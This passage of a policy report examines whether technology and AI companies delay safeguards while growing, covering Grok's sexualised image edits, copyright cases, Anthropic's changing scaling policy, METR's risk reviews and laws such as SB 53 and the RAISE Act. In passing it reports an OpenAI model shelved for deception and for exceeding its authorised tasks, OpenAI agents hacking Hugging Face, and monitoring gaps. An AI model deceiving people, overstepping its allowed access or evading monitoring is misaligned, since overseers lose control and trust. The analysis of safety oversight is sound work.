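Musk first blamed users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but meant that people had to pay X to make abusive ones. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. On 14 January, about three weeks after the images began to spread, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people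 into revealing clothing. Reuters reporters could still obtain some sexualised images in early February, so X had done less than it announced.

Nobody has published internal documents that explain why xAI launched the feature this way. CNN, citing someone familiar with the company, reported that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok. That suggests he dislikes restrictions in general, which could reflect his politics as much as a plan for growth. A need to learn from use is also a poor explanation for the launch, because The Verge had exposed a similar failure months earlier.

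X had a secure position because of its network effect. Users couldn't avoid the harm by refusing to use Grok, because anyone else could apply it to the photographs those users had posted. The network effect thus protected xAI from some of the commercial cost of leaving the safeguard out. Governments forced the change, most of them by relying on existing laws about intimate images.

### Some companies held products back

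Google's decision not to release Shazeer and De Freitas's chatbot is the best-known example of restraint. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had rejected the pair's requests because the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT and took the lead. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said that big technology companies made missteps after that, which let OpenAI build its position.

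This looks similar to Google Video's defeat by YouTube, though the outcome was less final. Altman said in the same interview that Google was now doing "incredible work", so Google had lost the lead by arriving late but could still compete. Google may also have been cautious partly for commercial reasons, since a chatbot that answered questions directly threatened its advertising business.

OpenAI has also held back Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It demonstrated the tool in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners because of the danger of impersonation, and a year later it still hadn't released it widely. Moonvalley, Asteria's parent company, trains its video generator, Marey, only on material it has permission to use, according to Newcomer. Marey shows that a company can build a video generator this way, but not that doing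 so is as profitable as training on material without permission.

Anthropic released Claude Fable in June 2026 as a restricted version of a more powerful model, Mythos, with safeguards against hacking and building biological weapons, according to The Information (2026). Anthropic had previously downloaded millions of pirated books. A developer's record on one safeguard is therefore a weak guide to its behaviour on another, particularly when the risks are as different as copyright infringement and loss of life.

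### Which cases fit the pattern?

The delays ranged from three days to more than three years, and the seriousness of the harm does not explain the difference. The two services used by lonely or distressed teenagers took longest to add strong protections, although the harm there was the hardest to undo. Some harms were easier to spot. Disney's lawyers could see Mickey Mouse in a Sora clip and threaten to sue the same day, but authors couldn't see their books in a training set, and parents often couldn't see their children's conversations.

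The evidence of motive is stronger in some cases than in others. Anthropic's emails came out in a lawsuit, and OpenAI's Shetty and Suno's investor volunteered their reasons. For the protection of minors and for Grok, the public has mostly allegations, press reports and the order of events. Any of those cases could move to a different row of the table if a court released the companies' messages.

| Case | Knew of a usable safeguard? | Was growth a reason? | Secure position first? | What ended the delay | Result |
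|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 and copyright | Yes | Yes, according to an executive | No | Protests from copyright owners, after 3 days | Looks similar, but gave way too early |
| Anthropic's books | Yes | Probably, along with cost | No | Legal worries, after about 3 years; a lawsuit brought payment | Looks similar, but complied while still a challenger |
| Suno | Yes | Probably, according to an investor | Doubtful | Lawsuits, after about 2 years | Nearest match among the copyright cases |
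| Udio | Yes | No direct evidence | No | Lawsuits, after 18 months | Motive unproven, and complied from weakness |
| Character.AI and minors | Yes for helpline messages, partly for age checks | Speed mattered, but no direct evidence on safeguards | No | Deaths and lawsuits, after about 3 years | Motive unproven, and the company failed |
| ChatGPT and minors | Yes, by March 2023 at the latest | No direct evidence | Largely | A death and a lawsuit, after almost 3 years | Fits on knowledge and timing, motive missing |
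| Grok and real people | Yes | No direct evidence | Yes, through X, before launch | Governments, after about 3 weeks | Motive missing, and a secure position did not bring the safeguard |

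## Do leading AI developers delay safeguards against catastrophic harm?

Leading AI developers adopted some safeguards against catastrophic harm early, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back models they could have sold. But the most expensive safeguards increasingly depend on what competitors do. Anthropic did nearly the reverse of growing first and complying later. In 2023, when it was small, it promised to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and it dropped that promise in February 2026, when it was one of the leaders.

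Catastrophic harms include an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon and AI agents sabotaging the company that runs them. Safeguards against these harms take time and money and reduce a developer's lead over competitors, but they drive away few customers. If AI developers followed the platforms' pattern, small or trailing developers would delay these safeguards and those with a secure lead would adopt them.

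### Who published a safety framework first?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

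| Developer | First framework | Position at the time | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Small challenger, six months after Claude's launch | Dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Leader, thanks to ChatGPT | Added a clause in April 2025 that lets it respond to a competitor's lower standards |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Part of a dominant search company, but behind OpenAI in chatbots | Added harmful manipulation to its list of risks in September 2025 |
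| Meta | February 2025 | Dominant in social media, behind in AI | Let outside evaluators assess its internal AI agents in early 2026 |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | New company, trying to catch up | Finished three months after its own deadline and after releasing Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | None by the end of 2025 | Behind the American leaders | Nothing to revise by then, though both had signed a general Chinese industry pledge in 2024 |

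The order in which the companies moved only partly fits the prediction. Anthropic is the clear exception because it moved first despite having the weakest commercial position of the first four companies. Meta, which took almost 17 months longer than Anthropic, is another exception if "position" means wealth and market power. But Meta fits the prediction if "position" means standing in AI, because it was trailing there, as were xAI and the Chinese developers.

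Government deadlines explain several of the frameworks' publication dates better than either kind of position does. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft as the summit opened. Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the 16, missed the deadline.

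A framework also places little immediate burden on a developer if its demands apply only to future models. Anthropic first had to use its stricter protections, known as ASL-3, in May 2025, 20 months after it announced the policy. They include filters that block dangerous requests about weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Eight days earlier, the company had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic still introduced demanding safeguards, but its 2023 promise was less of a burden at the time than it looked.

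AI developers' safety frameworks remain mostly voluntary. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law.

### Models that Anthropic and OpenAI held back

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Dario Amodei said the company was waiting for stronger safeguards against hacking. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote.

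This is close to the opposite of what YouTube's founders did in 2005. Anthropic knew its product could do harm and gave up sales while it built the safeguard. It also seems to have lost valuable time, because by October it judged that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, Anthropic had no general release for about half of its eight-month lead in this area.

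There are two reasons for caution. Amodei was defending his company, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) admires several of its safety decisions but thinks other considerations forced some of them. The delay also fits the pattern, since a leader several months ahead can wait four months, while a company that is a month behind may feel it can't.

The wait did not end the argument about whether Mythos was ready. Stan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown but still released the model and filed to go public, before the US government made it withdraw its most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

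OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after tests of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, September 2026).

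OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its next major release by only weeks. The decision is also weaker evidence of sacrifice than the Mythos delay, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product that business customers would have had their own reasons to avoid. Mythos's skill at hacking, by contrast, was a selling point for some customers as well as a danger to everyone else.

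Still, OpenAI tested the model before release, found a problem and acted on it without waiting for a lawsuit. No company in the previous section's six cases did that.

### Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists safeguards the company will maintain whatever its competitors do, including the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also recommends safeguards for the whole industry, including security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model's weights, but Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

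The company's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful people will build the same dangerous technology, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. One of its executives told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

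OpenAI's Varun Shetty had defended Sora's loose copyright rules in much the same way. Anthropic's reasoning is more careful and the stakes are higher in its case, but both companies knew of a safeguard and delayed it because of competition. The revision therefore meets the conditions on knowledge and growth for the parts of the old policy that were feasible.

Not all of these safeguards were feasible. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues that the highest level of security is currently impossible for anyone. A company isn't delaying a safeguard if no one can build it yet. He also argues that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

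Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to see it as the best of three bad options. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise on paper and used an escape clause to avoid it. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. I think they are right about honesty, but the option they prefer doesn't reduce the safety problem.

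Even if a company is open about reserving the right to release a dangerous model, it can still release it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, focuses on trust, because Anthropic had let people believe its earlier commitments were firmer than they were.

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between September 2023 and February 2026, and four more by 8 July. Frequent changes are reasonable when AI is developing this fast, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to any one version.

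### What happens if a competitor releases first?

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which grew over time. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds.

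Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could reduce them if others didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and promises more in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
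- **Competitors are careful.** If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match them, and delay if necessary.

The first promise almost puts "grow first, comply later" in writing, except that it depends on a technical lead instead of market power. It could also achieve little. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique posted under a username, estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters. The second promise resembles the conditional agreements in the race models, but a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

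Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Under its framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model is less likely to meet that test once a competitor has released something just as dangerous.

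Each clause is defensible by itself, because one company's restraint prevents less harm when the same danger already exists elsewhere. Together, the clauses could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

### Have outsiders found that Anthropic kept its commitments?

The best independent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the dangers of AI models. It has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic published in 2026 under its new policy. Each time, METR agreed that the risk was low but did not agree that Anthropic had shown this.

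| METR's work | Its view of the risk | Main criticism | Limits on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI automating research | Very low | Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this | METR saw some private material |
| October 2026, on misaligned models | Low | This owed more to limited capabilities than to safeguards | METR relied on one internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication |
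| November 2026, on AI automating research | Low in July | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold | METR saw extensive private data, and Anthropic could redact it |

The first review, by METR (2026), found that Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, led METR to agree that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone.

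The October review bears most directly on whether safeguards are keeping up. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the models were probably safe mainly because they weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, based on examples it had withheld from the public.

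This finding doesn't prove that Anthropic is delaying a safeguard, because nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model is aligned. Tools for monitoring, however, do exist. The August report disclosed that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, one of several lapses Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons, as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic had not noticed that gap, so it failed to carry out a commitment rather than deciding to postpone one.

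In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated progress, citing the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Karnofsky's concern that a company will be slow to declare that it has crossed a threshold when doing so would bring burdensome requirements may therefore apply to the new policy too.

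METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. The redactions may well protect the public, but they also help Anthropic keep its lead.

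The company's record on procedure is better. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months and published the second about six months after the first. It also sought outside reviews before its policy required them, and gave METR much more access in the autumn than for the October review.

Outsiders know less about the other developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not xAI or the Chinese companies, took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents might act against their own developers. In 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety information.

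### The "race to the top" and its critics

On 19 October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things that seemed inconsistent with Anthropic's warnings about AI. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the company's weaker safety policy and a separate compliance document with no binding rules on models used inside the company. He also cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

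Amodei replied two days later with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included delaying Mythos, supporting a California safety law, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and using biological filters so strict that competitors cited them in sales pitches against Anthropic. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled three of Calvin's other points better.

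The list rests on an argument that Amodei calls the "race to the top". A developer that builds powerful AI responsibly shows that a safeguard is affordable, which pressures competitors to copy it. Amodei says this works far better if the developer is at the frontier, where customers and governments pay attention. The argument implies that a safety-minded company should stay at the frontier, even if that means forgoing some safeguards that would slow it down.

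The spread of safety frameworks supports the first part. Competitors copied Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Williams and Freund say such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the policy's spread somewhat weakens the claim about the frontier, because Anthropic had a good model in 2023 but was a small company with a fraction of OpenAI's users. Governments' deadlines also helped the frameworks spread.

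Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company, Anthropic, was winning and preparing to sell shares. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse, but argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

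Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading developer to invest too little in safety. He thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as OpenAI's, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He also notes that companies could face antitrust lawsuits if they agreed to slow down together, which would make acting responsibly harder even for companies that wanted to.

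### Can outsiders tell this argument from an excuse?

A company that sincerely wants influence and one that only wants customers can look identical in the short run, because both will build quickly, raise money and reject a safeguard that would lose them the lead. Amodei's sincerity doesn't settle the matter, because a sincere company can keep finding reasons not to slow down yet. The difference has to show in what the company does when safety would set it back.

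| Conduct | Expected of a company that is only deferring | Expected if the argument holds | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for safeguards before a scandal | Rare | Regular | The Mythos delay and strict biological filters |
| Commitments as its position improves | Loose until someone forces a change | Stricter | Dropped the promise to pause, but kept its existing protections |
| Bad news about itself | Hidden | Published | Disclosed lapses, but redacted much of METR's evidence |
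| Using its lead for safety | Always later | On terms that outsiders can check | Has written terms, but decides for itself whether they apply |

The second and fourth rows count most against Anthropic. If a company needs to be at the frontier to be safe, it should become more willing to accept binding limits once it gets there. It could let an outside body decide whether it has a significant lead, or state in advance how many weeks of that lead it will give up. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding steps, such as setting minimum staffing for safety goals and requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. It would also be a good sign if Anthropic supported laws that restricted it as much as its competitors.

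On 30 November 2026, Amodei said Anthropic was delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had contrasted the company's speed with his calls to slow down. Delaying training is a bigger step than delaying a release, because the company can't use an untrained model for its own research.

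Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Investors may value caution, or they may have taken the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be. Either way, a delay that raises the share price is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety. It would be much stronger evidence if a competitor caught up during the delay and Anthropic still waited.

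## Do laws let companies grow before they must comply?

Some laws impose fewer duties on companies until they grow. EU copyright law lets small new platforms operate without an upload filter, and California requires less of AI developers until they earn more than $500 million a year. Legislators wanted to spare companies that could not afford the full duties. This approach suits copyright better than AI, because a small video site can do only limited damage, whereas a small developer could release a very dangerous model.

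### How the EU made platforms filter uploads

The EU's 2019 copyright directive largely reversed the arrangement under which YouTube grew. Its Article 17, headed *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, treats a platform as using copyrighted works itself when it shows the public what users have uploaded. The platform therefore needs the owners' permission. Without it, the platform is liable unless it can show that it has:

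- made best efforts to get permission
- made best efforts, by the industry's high professional standards, to keep out works that owners have identified
- removed works promptly after a valid notice, and made best efforts to stop users from uploading them again

What counts as "best efforts" depends on the platform's size and audience, the kind of material its users upload, and the cost of suitable tools. A platform can therefore comply even if some infringing videos get through, whereas a judge told Napster to get infringement down to zero.

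A service that has been open in the EU for less than three years and has an annual turnover below €10 million has lighter duties. It must still seek licences and respond to notices, but it doesn't have to block works in advance. If it averaged more than 5 million unique visitors a month in the previous calendar year, it must also try to keep out works it has already removed.

This rule would probably have changed YouTube's behaviour less than one might expect. YouTube would have had the lighter duties from 2005 until Google bought it in November 2006, unless its revenue passed €10 million first. The purchase would have ended them because the EU counts a parent company's revenue as part of turnover. Even without the rule, YouTube began matching audio three months after the purchase. The main difference is that YouTube would have had to seek licences from the start.

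### Lawful uploads and the Polish challenge

Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the blocking duties, arguing that they threatened freedom of expression. The court refused on 26 April 2022. According to IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the judges accepted that platforms currently have no real alternative to automatic filters.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19 Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022) holds that the duty to check uploads in advance is lawful because it comes with sufficient safeguards. Under Article 17, cooperation between platforms and copyright owners must not block lawful uploads. The article protects quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Platforms must also offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews each decision to block or remove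 an upload.

The judges also said that a filter that can't adequately tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones would violate freedom of expression, and that a platform doesn't have to block material if it would need to make its own legal assessment first. Fingerprinting can't recognise a parody, so it is hard to reconcile with these limits.

National governments had to work out the details, and the court told them to balance the competing rights. German law, for example, presumes that certain short extracts, including up to 15 seconds of music, are lawful when users combine them with other material. Software can measure an extract's length, but length alone doesn't determine whether the use is lawful.

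### Has the exemption helped new platforms?

Hardly any services seem to use the lighter duties in Article 17(6). The European Commission questioned national governments and interested companies for its *Assessment of the impact of Article 17(6) of Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2024). Of the 23 governments that replied, only one had identified a service with the lighter duties. France's regulator searched for such services and found only large platforms.

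A few governments said the exemption gave start-ups time to grow in a market dominated by a handful of very large services. Fourteen respondents representing copyright owners feared that services would abuse it, and some alleged that services kept changing their legal form to stay exempt. Neither side had much evidence. The owners' representatives offered only anecdotes, and no platform answered the consultation.

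It was also early to judge. Only four of the 27 member states had met the June 2021 deadline for writing the directive into national law, and the last did so in August 2024. The Commission must review the whole directive, but not before 7 June 2026.

The exemption may be too narrow to matter, or small services may be using it unnoticed, since they don't have to register. It may also address the wrong obstacle. It saves a new video site money on a filter, but the site still has to persuade people to leave YouTube, where the viewers and uploaders already are.

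### When do AI laws start to apply?

AI laws use computing power as well as company size to decide who must comply. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). These developers must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

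Developers have further duties if they and their affiliates together earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a frontier safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

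Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can stay in the lighter category after its revenue passes the threshold. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027, for example, wouldn't need a safety framework until January 2028. OpenAI earned only tens of millions of dollars in 2022, so under the same revenue test it could have stayed in the lighter category throughout 2023, ChatGPT's first full year.

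New York moved closer to this approach when it amended its own law, the RAISE Act. The governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with California's revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

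A developer spends money on computing before it has a product and earns revenue only once people buy it. New York's switch from a test based on computing spending to one based on revenue therefore postponed the full duties until after a company has succeeded. The amendment also removed the original ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The penalties are small for developers large enough to be subject to the full duties. These developers have annual revenue over $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

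From 1 January 2027, a large developer can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement described in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not whether its models are safe. Registration has already opened, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

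The EU's AI Act gives developers extra time to bring their older models into compliance. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the rules took effect. This rewards companies for launching before the deadline, but the reward is small because developers replace their leading models within months. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cutoff, which suggests it didn't think the extra time was worth rushing for.

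A delay to the Act's other rules could matter more. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. That would give companies more time to sell AI for these uses without the required safeguards.

| Rule | Main threshold | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
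| EU copyright directive, Article 17 | Three years in operation or €10 million turnover | Best efforts to block identified works | National laws due by June 2021 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, then $500 million in revenue | Basic disclosure, then a safety framework | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California's | Similar duties, plus registration for large developers | January 2027 |
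| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, plus risk management for the most powerful models | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| US access before release | The most capable models | Government access up to 30 days before release | Since June 2026, formally voluntary |

The US federal government, by contrast, intervenes before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

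Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, also finds a strong implication that uncooperative companies would face restrictions on their releases. This gives the government leverage even over a company with little revenue. But a developer can't easily prepare for a requirement that depends on officials' discretion, and a later administration could drop it without changing any law.

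### Do thresholds spare the right companies?

The case for thresholds is that many compliance costs don't depend on a company's size. Suppose a safety team costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of a developer's revenue if it earns $500 million a year, but half if it earns $10 million. Without an exemption, the smaller company might close or never start, leaving larger companies with less competition.

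The damage from an exemption from copyright duties is also fairly limited, because a site with few visitors can't show a pirated film to many people, and Article 17 adds a duty once the audience is large.

AI breaks this link between a company's size and the harm it can do. A developer with a handful of customers could still help one of them build a weapon. Models that anyone can download are a particular problem because they may spread to millions of computers while earning their developer nothing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about small models that users can customise until few protections remain.

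California's legislators acknowledged this problem in the opening findings of SB 53. They wrote that the law aims to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but that such companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the thresholds.

The computing threshold suits catastrophic risk better than the revenue threshold because it applies before a model has any users. It will become less reliable as developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computing. The computing threshold also makes a revenue exemption harder to justify, because a training run of 10^26 operations probably costs tens of millions of dollars, and a company that can pay for one can usually afford to write a safety framework. Revenue plus money raised from investors would be a better measure of what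 a company can afford than revenue alone.

### Do large companies want rules that only they can afford?

EFF fears that compulsory filters would entrench YouTube. It argues that competitors couldn't match what Content ID pays copyright owners. Licensing a filter doesn't solve that problem, and creators who dislike Content ID would have no other platform to turn to.

The Commission's consultation did little to settle the question of cost. A start-up representative called the removal duties especially burdensome for small companies, and some copyright owners said everyone could afford the technology, but nobody supplied figures.

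YouTube's opposition to the EU directive complicates the argument. It campaigned against the proposal in 2018, even though it already had Content ID. It should have welcomed a rule that only burdened its competitors, but this one also threatened YouTube with liability for what its filter missed. A large company may therefore oppose a rule even if it can afford to comply more easily than its competitors.

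AI developers are asking for more regulation. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on using AI to speed up AI development, and control over the pace of frontier progress. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, and the government could block training or releases.

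David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called this "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him objecting that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses customise for their own use.

David Sacks had made a similar charge before. In *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Hallas (2026) reported in September that Sacks had suggested an Anthropic researcher's resignation was "orchestrated". The resignation had prompted new calls for reform.

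Sacks is right about costs, but a threshold could exempt most small companies. Amodei describes his proposal as legislation for frontier AI, which wouldn't obviously cover a business adapting a small model. However, SB 53's computing total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, so a small company that customises a very large model might have to ask a lawyer whether the law applies to it.

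The five principles would also affect competitors differently. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so making these practices compulsory would burden it less than a company starting from nothing. The waiting period would mainly affect the leaders, because a newcomer wouldn't yet have a model powerful enough to trigger it. But if all the leaders waited equally long, Anthropic would stay ahead of the others. The power to block releases would expose Anthropic to a serious risk, as the government showed in June.

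Some critics object to who is making the proposals. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulation but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. In his September proposals, Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to supervisors inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's November proposals partly address this objection, since they would give the government legal powers.

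In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, Byrne (2026) objects to regulation itself. He agrees with Sacks that Anthropic can slow down whenever it likes, and argues that US law generally protects writing software as free expression. He also warns that coordination between Anthropic and OpenAI, by far the largest companies in the market, could breach competition law.

Anthropic has slowed down on its own, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks. But a careful company that acts alone can fall behind its competitors, so asking for a law that binds everyone is not good evidence of regulatory capture. It makes more sense to judge each rule by whom it would burden.

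The new Congress may soon have to make that judgement. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both houses in January.

### Which rules would make companies stop waiting?

A rule can make waiting impossible, more expensive or simply shorter. The four main options do this in different ways.

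| Remedy | Effect on the incentive to delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions before release | The company earns nothing from the product until it adds the safeguard | Regulators must know what to require |
| Strict liability | A penalty becomes more likely, because victims don't have to prove carelessness | The company can't pay more than it owns |
| Compulsory insurance | The company pays for the risk from the start | Insurers may be unable to estimate the risk |
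| Phased duties | The company knows when waiting must end | It can still grow without the safeguard first |

Legal conditions that a company must meet before release have the most direct effect. They remove the advantage of launching early without protection, and they work even if the company has no money to pay a fine. But a badly chosen condition can keep a useful product off the market. If a law in 2005 had required reliable matching of films and television, YouTube probably couldn't have opened until 2007. A requirement to keep checking thumbnails would have been crude, but YouTube could have met it.

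A regulator can also penalise a company by slowing it down. In the model used by Bova and colleagues, an unsafe developer usually reaches the market first unless a regulator catches it. If the regulator catches it and holds it to half the speed of a careful competitor, the unsafe developer still wins a third of the time. It could not win while the regulator blocked it.

Conditions on release can't prevent harm that happens before release, for example if an AI agent escapes its controls during testing. Amodei's waiting period would cover part of the period before release, because it would apply before a developer used a new model for its own research.

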